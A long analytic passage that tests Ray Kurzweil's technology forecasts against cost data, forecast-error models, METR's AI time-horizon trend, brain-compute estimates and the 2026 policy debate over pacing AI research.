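François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer addressed both problems in 2022 by studying American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered aircraft and ships because it needed them to fight, whether or not their cost was falling. Orders also rose and fell abruptly, so experience did not grow steadily over time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed about half the fall in costs to experience and the other half to a trend over time that would have continued anyway.

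If the same split held for chips, a cost that halves every two years would take nearly four years to halve once experience stopped accumulating. Wartime aircraft may be a poor guide to chips, but recent sales of AI chips also suggest that cost doesn't depend on production alone. The computing power sold each quarter rose fortyfold between early 2023 and late 2025. At the 40 per cent rate implied by Kurzweil's memory figures, performance per dollar should have risen about fifteenfold, but it rose only 2.5-fold. This test is rough because AI chips share factories and methods with other chips, whose production grew much more slowly.

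Wally Rhines, a veteran of the chip industry, thinks the experience curve underlies Moore's law and is close to a law of nature. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes Rhines's finding that, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, the cost of an electronic switch fell by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Rhines argues that we will inevitably keep reducing the cost "since we always have", which is a weak reason. Even if he is right, the cost falls along the curve only if people keep buying switches.

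### Three technologies with different support

Kurzweil's three main examples differ in who pays for progress and whether anyone sets a target.

| | Chips | DNA sequencing | Functional MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | consumers, businesses and AI companies | research centres, later also hospitals | a small number of research centres |
| Shared target | industry road map | $1,000 genome | none |
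| Recent pace | doubling every 1.7 to 2 years | halving every 33 months since 2012 | doubling every 4.6 years by volume |
| Fastest period | halving every 11 months, 1985–1995 | halving every 5 months, 2008–2011 | – |

Sequencing is the best evidence that a public target can speed up progress. In 2004 NHGRI began funding new methods, aiming for a $1,000 genome within ten years. It estimated the cost at the time at nearly $20 million, so the cost had to halve every eight or nine months, more than twice as fast as the existing trend. The sequencing centres came close, reaching $1,245 in October 2015. The grants totalled roughly $200 million, very little by the standards of the chip industry. They weren't solely responsible for the progress, because the companies behind the first of the new machines had started work before 2004.

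Competition probably mattered too. For much of the 2010s Illumina sold most of the world's sequencing machines, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of trying to protect a monopoly by buying Pacific Biosciences. The $100 and $80 genomes came from Illumina's rivals. It is hard to know how much of the slowdown after 2012 was due to weak competition and how much to the method's maturity.

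Of the three technologies, brain scanning has the smallest market and the slowest progress, which fits the view that money drives the trends. But physics also limits it the most, because finer scans take much longer. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of money from that of physics. A comparison within brain imaging is a better clue. Methods that use light sensors developed for phones have improved much faster than electrodes. The physics of the two also differs, but a technology without a large market of its own can evidently benefit from parts developed for a larger one.

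### The 2026 debate over pacing AI

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The request makes sense only if people can choose the pace. But the letter also says that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, much as Mody describes chip makers.

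In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later. Not all of them wanted a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

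In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now expected an extra year or two to be very useful. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation but still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

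One proposal, reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would slow the feedback in Kurzweil's third premise by making a powerful new model wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more advanced one. If a generation of models takes six months to develop, a 90-day wait slows progress by about a third. If AI cut the development time to one month, the same wait would slow progress by three-quarters. It would also limit the industry to about four generations a year, however fast the research became. This minimum time per generation would prevent the unlimited acceleration that occurs in equations with an exponent above 1. The limit would be looser in practice, since companies could keep using older models during the wait.

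Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own models, with an exception for safety work. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Critics object to the proposal from opposite directions. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, asks who would restrain the officials in charge of the restrictions. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from new competitors. Even if this last criticism is right about who benefits, the proposal could still be effective, because a cartel can slow an industry down.

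Competition is the harder problem. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if one leading company stopped, a rival would catch up within months. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies might need a year to catch up, or longer if they depend on American research and chips. Delaying progress any longer would require an agreement that includes China.

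An agreement looked unlikely in the autumn. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States, so his plan allows only a limited delay unless China slows down too. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing development but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate. Kurzweil had made the same objection in 2023, when he declined to support a six-month pause because those who agreed to it could fall behind those who didn't.

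The chip industry shows that rivals can coordinate their pace for decades, but its road map helped every company do what it already wanted to do and was not meant to stop any of them from moving faster. An agreement to slow down gives each member a reason to cheat, so the others need a way to check. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies is meant to provide one. Such an agreement also carries antitrust risks, the subject of Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026), so the companies may need the government's permission.

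## How far ahead can a trend be projected?

Exponential trends in technology are steady enough to forecast, but the errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. For computer hardware, a typical error is a factor of two to six after ten years and four to eighteen after twenty. The best tests of such forecasts stop at twenty years, but Kurzweil's 2005 book looks forty years ahead. His fifth premise is therefore reasonable for a decade or so if the forecast gives a wide range. Projecting an *acceleration* decades ahead is much riskier, and doing so caused nearly half of his overestimate for computing.

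### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts against historical cost records. They started with records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, milk, beer and many chemicals. Most of the records came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. For each of the other 53, they forecast costs from past years by extending the average change of the previous five years, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to twenty years ahead.

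In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and s is the standard deviation of the shocks. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line and assume that cost tends to return to it after a bad year. In a random walk, the trend instead continues from wherever the shock left it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's comparison with a gas, because a gas returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

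If the shocks are independent, a forecast T years ahead from m years of past changes has an error in log cost of roughly

variance = s²(T + T²/m)

The first term, T, comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of m shocks has a variance of s²/m, and an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by T over the forecast, which multiplies its variance by T². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the growth rate adds more variance than the later shocks do.

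If s = 0.2, m = 20 and T = 20, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 20) = 1.6, the standard deviation is 1.26, and e^1.26 is about 3.5. If the central forecast is $1, the cost has about a two-thirds chance of being between 28 cents and $3.50. The 95 per cent range is about 8 cents to $12.50.

Real errors were larger than this formula implies, because a year of unusually fast or slow improvement tends to be followed by another of the same kind, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond matched the observed errors by letting each year's change include 63 per cent of the previous year's shock. In the example, that raises the typical error from a factor of 3.5 to about 5.5. The percentage is uncertain, since most of the records cover only ten to twenty years and direct estimates from them average well below 63 per cent.

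Over periods longer than eleven years, progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast. Fewer records are long enough to test this, but the same bias would make Kurzweil's long-range projections too optimistic.

### From errors in cost to errors in dates

The table applies the formulas to four of the technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility. In each range, the lower figure is for independent shocks and the higher one is for correlated shocks. The last column is the error divided by the yearly rate of progress, which is roughly how many years the error would move a predicted date.

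| Technology | Years of data | Halving time in years | s | Typical error after 20 years | Equivalent in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 4- to 6-fold | 3–4 |
| Memory chips | 37 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 8- to 18-fold | 5–6 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 6.9 | 0.15 | 2- to 3-fold | 8–12 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 430- to 3,500-fold | 7–10 |

The last column supports Kurzweil's argument that a large error in a projected quantity can mean a small error in the date. A sixfold error in the cost of a transistor corresponds to less than four years of progress. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, so a fast trend gives less certainty about dates than its speed suggests.

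These figures can also be used to judge Kurzweil's computing forecast for 2026, which was about 315 times too high at 8-bit precision, or about eight doublings. Just under four of those doublings came from his assumption that the doubling time would keep shrinking. If he had extended the rate his curve gives for 2000, a doubling every 1.2 years, he would have been about 22 times too high. Assuming the volatility of transistor prices and correlated shocks, an error of that size is about one and a half standard deviations for a 26-year forecast, so it would not have been surprising.

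The two DNA forecasts tested earlier, starting from 2006 and 2012, missed by factors of 26 and 60 in opposite directions. Errors of that size are unremarkable for a technology with s = 0.83. Nobody could have calculated that value in 2006, however, because the cost fell fairly smoothly until late 2007. Volatility measured in a calm period is of little use for predicting the next change of method. Farmer and Lafond's tests include such changes, and their forecasts still work reasonably well across many technologies, but that is of limited help to someone who needs a forecast for only one.

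### Solar panels and later tests

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar panels from 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The price fell considerably faster than that over the rest of the decade.

The 2017 paper *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is accurate.

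In 2022 Rupert Way, Farmer and two colleagues applied probabilistic forecasts of this kind to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They concluded that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the fossil-fuel system. They also checked 2,905 earlier projections of solar costs for 2010–2020, taken from models used in climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

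Modellers who expected progress in solar power to slow down did much worse than a straight-line projection would have, which is probably the best evidence for taking trends seriously. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

### How much depends on the doubling time

Small differences in a growth rate become very large over the 21 years between Kurzweil's book and 2026.

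| Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|
| 12 months | about 2 million-fold |
| 18 months | about 16,000-fold |
| 24 months | about 1,450-fold |

Even a careful modern estimate of a growth rate leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the doubling time of AI chip performance, 1.4 to 2.3 years, implies a gain of between 560-fold and 33,000-fold over the next 21 years. Growth at either rate would look like a healthy exponential on a logarithmic chart. Most of the uncertainty in such a projection is present when it is made, because Epoch's series covers only about three years. For a 21-year projection from three years of data, the error term for the uncertain growth rate is seven times as large as the term for future shocks.

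### How a trend can look better than it is

People usually chart a technology after it has improved, and this selection bias is hard to correct. In Farmer and Lafond's data, only five of the 53 technologies halved in cost in less than two years: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The next fastest, polyester fibre, took nearly six years. This supports Kurzweil's view that information technologies are different. But a forecaster who looks only at those five will expect too much from a technology that hasn't yet shown similar progress.

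Farmer and Lafond's sample has a milder version of the problem. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster partway through that record couldn't have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 per cent a year. They report that their main results are not sensitive to which series they include, so the effect on their error formula may be small.

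Projections depend on the start and end dates of the data more than is clear from most charts. The average yearly change in a series is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel out. One unusual year at either end can therefore distort the projection. The cost of sequencing halves every five months in a chart of 2008–2011, but every 33 months in one that starts in 2012.

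A forecaster can also change the measure when progress stalls. Chip designers made real gains after clock speeds stalled, and a broad measure such as computing per dollar can legitimately include them. But a chart that always switches to the fastest-improving component can hide a slowdown. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing a measure in advance and keeping it, while correcting for changes in quality, as NHGRI did when it raised the coverage it assumed for short reads.

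A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't establish a law, because a random walk with strong drift and the early part of an S-curve also look nearly straight.

### Which of the three trends can be extended?

A trend is safer to extend if the record is long, the yearly changes are steady, engineers understand what causes the improvement, and someone will keep paying for it. Computing does best on all of these. It has improved rapidly since the 1940s, its volatility is moderate for such a fast trend, and the methods behind the next few years of progress are already in development. Its weak point is funding, because spending on AI chips can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. At Epoch's current doubling time, performance per dollar would rise about 59-fold in ten years. If it is as volatile as transistor prices have been, the typical range is roughly 19- to 190-fold.

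I would give little weight to a comparable range for sequencing if it relied on data from before 2012, because the sudden fall in cost from 2008 to 2011 dominates those data.

The slower decline in sequencing costs since 2012 is a better basis for projection, but the public data end in 2022, and another change of method could push costs above or below the trend.

Brain imaging resolution fails nearly every test of whether a trend can be projected. We can't calculate its volatility because there is no consistent yearly series, only a handful of record scans made with different machines. The mechanism is well understood, but it makes the forecast less likely. Kurzweil's yearly doubling was never a measured trend that anyone could safely extend.

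### METR's trend in task length

The exponential trend people now argue about most is the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI takes.

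METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The horizon is 2^(α/β), the point at which the log-odds are zero and the chance is therefore even. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. The table also shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) at each rate.

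| Data from | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Time from 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 22 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 15 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold | 10 months |

In late 2026 the usual figure is still the middle one, a little over four months, with a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days.

The longest horizons are the least certain. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,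 2026), added evidence from new evaluations. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Can anyone extend METR's trend?

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, including failed attempts. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that is only about five months of progress.

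The meaning of a doubling is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The paper doesn't dispute the exponential growth, but a horizon is a statistical estimate, not a physical quantity like a transistor count. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. If so, a straight line may partly reflect the choice of scale.

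The measured trend also depends on the choice of task. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models on a broader range of subjects, without letting them write out their reasoning, and found a doubling time of 373 days. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations and staff judged none of them useful, although newer models came closer to the required standard than those of a year before.

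Naam makes the most concrete case against extending the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. At the current doubling time, a constant gap of that size would only delay the forecast, by just under two years, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

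OpenAI's figures are less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI reports that in March its agents succeeded at 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they succeeded at 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. The mix of tasks may have changed, but performance on real work also seems to be improving rapidly, with high reliability improving more slowly.

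The trend also depends on spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

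Other forecasters expect the trend to steepen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They rely heavily on METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

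It takes more data to establish an acceleration than a growth rate, and Kurzweil's experience with computing shows how badly a forecast can miss when it assumes an acceleration by mistake. But assuming that the old rate will continue can also lead to errors. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and the forecast was set higher in case progress had sped up. About a month after the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at around 12 hours.

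## From hardware and brain scans to a date for human-level AI

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much better in late 2026 than his argument for it. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by about 2020, and brain scans to supply most of the software within another decade. Hardware is far behind his curve, and the scans contributed almost nothing. AI advanced anyway, because developers trained neural networks on text and spent far more than $1,000 on computing. Several leading researchers now expect human-level AI by about 2029, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

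### How much computing does a brain do?

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying three rough numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

For the 2005 book, Kurzweil instead scaled up from parts of the brain that engineers could already imitate. Moravec had studied the retina, which checks for edges and movement about ten million times a second. His robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each check. The engineer Lloyd Watts had modelled how people locate sounds, and a group at the University of Texas had simulated a piece of the cerebellum, which coordinates movement.

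| Part imitated | Computing needed | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10⁹ instructions per second | weight (75,000 times) | 10¹⁴ |
| Locating sounds | 10¹¹ cps | share of neurons (0.1%) | 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 cerebellum neurons | 10⁸ cps | number of neurons (10¹¹) | 10¹⁵ |

He raised the result to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. That figure is for a machine that does what the brain does. Copying a particular person's mind might require simulating the inner workings of every neuron, which he estimated would take 10¹⁹.

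Kurzweil thinks the three estimates are about right because they agree. But all of them assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram or per neuron as the parts engineers had imitated. Two of those parts handle the early stages of sight and hearing, which researchers understand best. If the brain handles planning and language differently, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

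The most thorough later estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates based on what neurons and synapses do. These put the requirement between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. They assume 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, with 1 to 100 operations per signal. By these figures, Kurzweil's average of 200 calculations per second per connection is at least 200 times too high. But he also assumed fewer connections and only one operation per signal, which partly offsets the error, so his total falls inside the range.

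Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The table shows when $1,000, in 2000 dollars, would buy each amount at 8-bit precision if Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years holds.

| Estimate | Operations per second | When $1,000 buys it |
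|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | already |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2028 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2034 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2036 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, copying a person | 10¹⁹ | 2051 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10²¹ | 2062 |

A computer also needs memory. Kurzweil reasoned that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as the board positions a chess master recognises, and that professional knowledge is perhaps 1 per cent of what a person knows. At a million bits per chunk, a person's total knowledge comes to 10¹³ bits. He expected $1,000 to buy that much working memory by about 2018, but it cost roughly ten times as much then. Carlsmith warns that his own figures assume enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep the processors busy, a condition that real machines often fail to meet.

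### What a thousandfold error costs

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that if these estimates were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. Making up that difference requires ten doublings, which would take much longer at the rate Epoch measures.

| Error in the brain estimate | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay on his fitted curve | Delay at 1.7 years per doubling (range for 1.4 to 2.3 years) |
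|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 8 years | 9 years | 17 years (14–23) |
| Millionfold | 15 years | 16 years | 34 years (28–46) |
| Billionfold | 21 years | 24 years | 51 years (42–69) |

Kurzweil's point holds in a weaker form. A thousandfold error would delay the forecast by only seventeen years, but that is enough to move it from 2029 to 2046.

Kurzweil's 2005 chart projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) in 2025. He brought this date forward to about 2020 by assuming that specialised chips would be a thousand times more cost-effective for repetitive calculations, and that people would share the idle capacity of computers on the internet. Specialised chips have arrived, but today's price-performance figures already include them. AI developers mostly rent data centres and make almost no use of idle home computers.

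The sum of $1,000 is arbitrary, however. An organisation with more money can buy the same capacity much earlier, and Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ cps early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. No human-level AI followed, which fits his warning that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. The harder part of premise 6 is therefore the source of the software.

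### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that the software would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that developers would have to understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by then.

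Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance, so progress in understanding can slow even while instruments such as brain scanners improve. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* uses their example of a bird, where a complete diagram of the anatomy doesn't tell an engineer how the parts work together in flight. Similarly, a wiring diagram of the brain would leave out most of what its circuits do.

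Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer such criticisms. He argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks because the genome is small. He had made the same argument in 2001 in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to Jaron Lanier. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he estimated that only about 23 million bytes are useful information. A description of the brain's connections would be a million times larger than the genome, so the genome must specify a growth process that starts with partly random wiring and then organises itself through use.

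That is a good answer to the claim that every circuit in the brain has its own design, but a weaker answer to the complexity brake, because instructions that fit into 23 million bytes can still be very hard to discover and interpret. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry determines what the instructions do.

In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil also cited progress by Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. According to Edge, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by about 2031. Neuroscientists are far from that, and the fruit fly's brain is still the largest with a complete wiring diagram.

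Allen and Greaves have been right so far about the brain, but they were wrong about building an equivalent from scratch. They thought AI research was moving too slowly and that its programs were too brittle outside the narrow tasks they were designed for. Kurzweil's best counterexample in 2011 was Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He stressed that Watson got most of its knowledge by reading some 200 million pages of text, not from programmers typing it in. Watson's methods were soon out of date, but AI's later progress came mainly from learning from text.

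### Does software improve?

Lanier and others had objected that software doesn't improve the way hardware does. They argued that large programs become bloated and unreliable, and that faster chips merely let programmers keep writing them that way.

Kurzweil first answered with an example from his own industry, speech recognition. In 1985, speech-recognition software cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words, while in 2000 a program cost $50 and recognized 100,000. In 2011 he added the example of a planning problem studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

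One favourable example doesn't establish a general rate, and many programs have improved far less. But researchers have since measured progress in the software that premise 6 depends on. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14. AI algorithms have therefore improved faster than the chips they run on. If the two rates hold and their gains multiply, the training that a dollar buys doubles in just under six months.

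The software objection fails for AI because programmers don't write a neural network's abilities line by line. They write a fairly short learning procedure, and the abilities come from applying it to a great deal of data.

### Quiggin and the demand for computing

In *Singularity draft review*, a review posted on a blog in 2005, the economist John Quiggin accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper but questioned how much of the economy this would change. When he republished it in October 2026, he called the closing part, on the elasticity of demand, the most relevant to the current debate. His new subtitle compared superhuman AI with fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away.

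Elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a price. If the elasticity of demand for computing is ε, then

total spending ∝ price^(1 − ε)

At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so spending doesn't change. Ten years at Epoch's current rate would make computing 59 times cheaper. Over that decade, spending would fall by more than half at an elasticity of 0.8 and rise nearly eightfold at 1.5.

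Quiggin (2026) writes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the price elasticity of demand for information technology has been close to 1 for decades, so the sector has kept a broadly constant share of the economy. But Kurzweil has often said that spending on information technology grew by 18 per cent a year for half a century while the price halved annually, which implies an elasticity of about 1.24. The two figures may differ because they cover different periods, and the industry started from almost nothing.

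The amount of AI computing sold rose fortyfold between early 2023 and late 2025, while its price fell 2.5-fold. This appears to support Kurzweil, but the lower price was not the only cause. If it were, the price elasticity of demand would be 4. Buyers also wanted more computing because AI models had become more useful, and much of the money was spent in the hope of future revenue.

Quiggin sees two possible outcomes. If superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others largely unchanged, and investors will lose most of the money they put into data centres. In late November he found the second outcome a bit more plausible, though he said no one could tell for sure. His argument is more relevant to the Singularity than to human-level AI, because a machine can match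 human abilities before many customers are ready to pay for it.

### What happened instead

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs. They used 1.2 million labelled pictures and two graphics cards made for video games, and beat every rival by a wide margin. Developers then applied the same approach to language, training ever larger networks to predict the next piece of a text. The networks are loosely based on neurons, and the designers of some early ones drew on experiments with the visual system of cats, but none of the developers needed a detailed scan of a human brain.

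In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario", but he also described training massively parallel neural networks to read. He wrote that computers would understand what they read by the second decade of the century and could then go through all the world's books, magazines and journals. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Its understanding was patchy, but Kurzweil had forecast the method unusually well about twenty years earlier.

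The half of his argument about hardware held up better. Moravec once called computing power "the pacing factor for AI", a remark Carlsmith quotes, and progress since 2012 has followed computing power closely. Even Kurzweil's estimate of the brain gives a sensible scale. A brain that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second performs about 10²⁵ in its first thirty years:

10¹⁶ per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁵

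Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. AI became broadly useful at about the scale of computation that estimates for the brain suggest. The match is partly luck, since a child learns from far less text and inherits a good deal from evolution.

Kurzweil's mistake was to price the computing needed to *run* a brain, which he put at $1,000, when most of the expense of modern AI is in training and in serving many users at once. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. At today's prices, $2,000 worth of chips would take about 1,800 years to train GPT-4. Its developers trained it in months by using many thousands of chips.

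Running a trained model can take less computing power than Kurzweil expected. A network that uses 100 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each fragment of a word. At 50 fragments a second, that comes to 10¹³ operations per second, a thousandth of his figure for the brain. Leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so this is only an illustration. It helps explain how AI could arrive roughly on his schedule with hardware hundreds of times short of his curve, as spending and better algorithms compensated for the shortfall.

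### How his other predictions have done

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust the 2029 date. In March 2026 RIA Novosti reported his claim that 86 per cent of his predictions come true. The figure comes from a 2010 essay in which he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, most of them from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent.

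Other graders have been much harsher. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. The ratings split about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who rated more than half the statements as plainly false.

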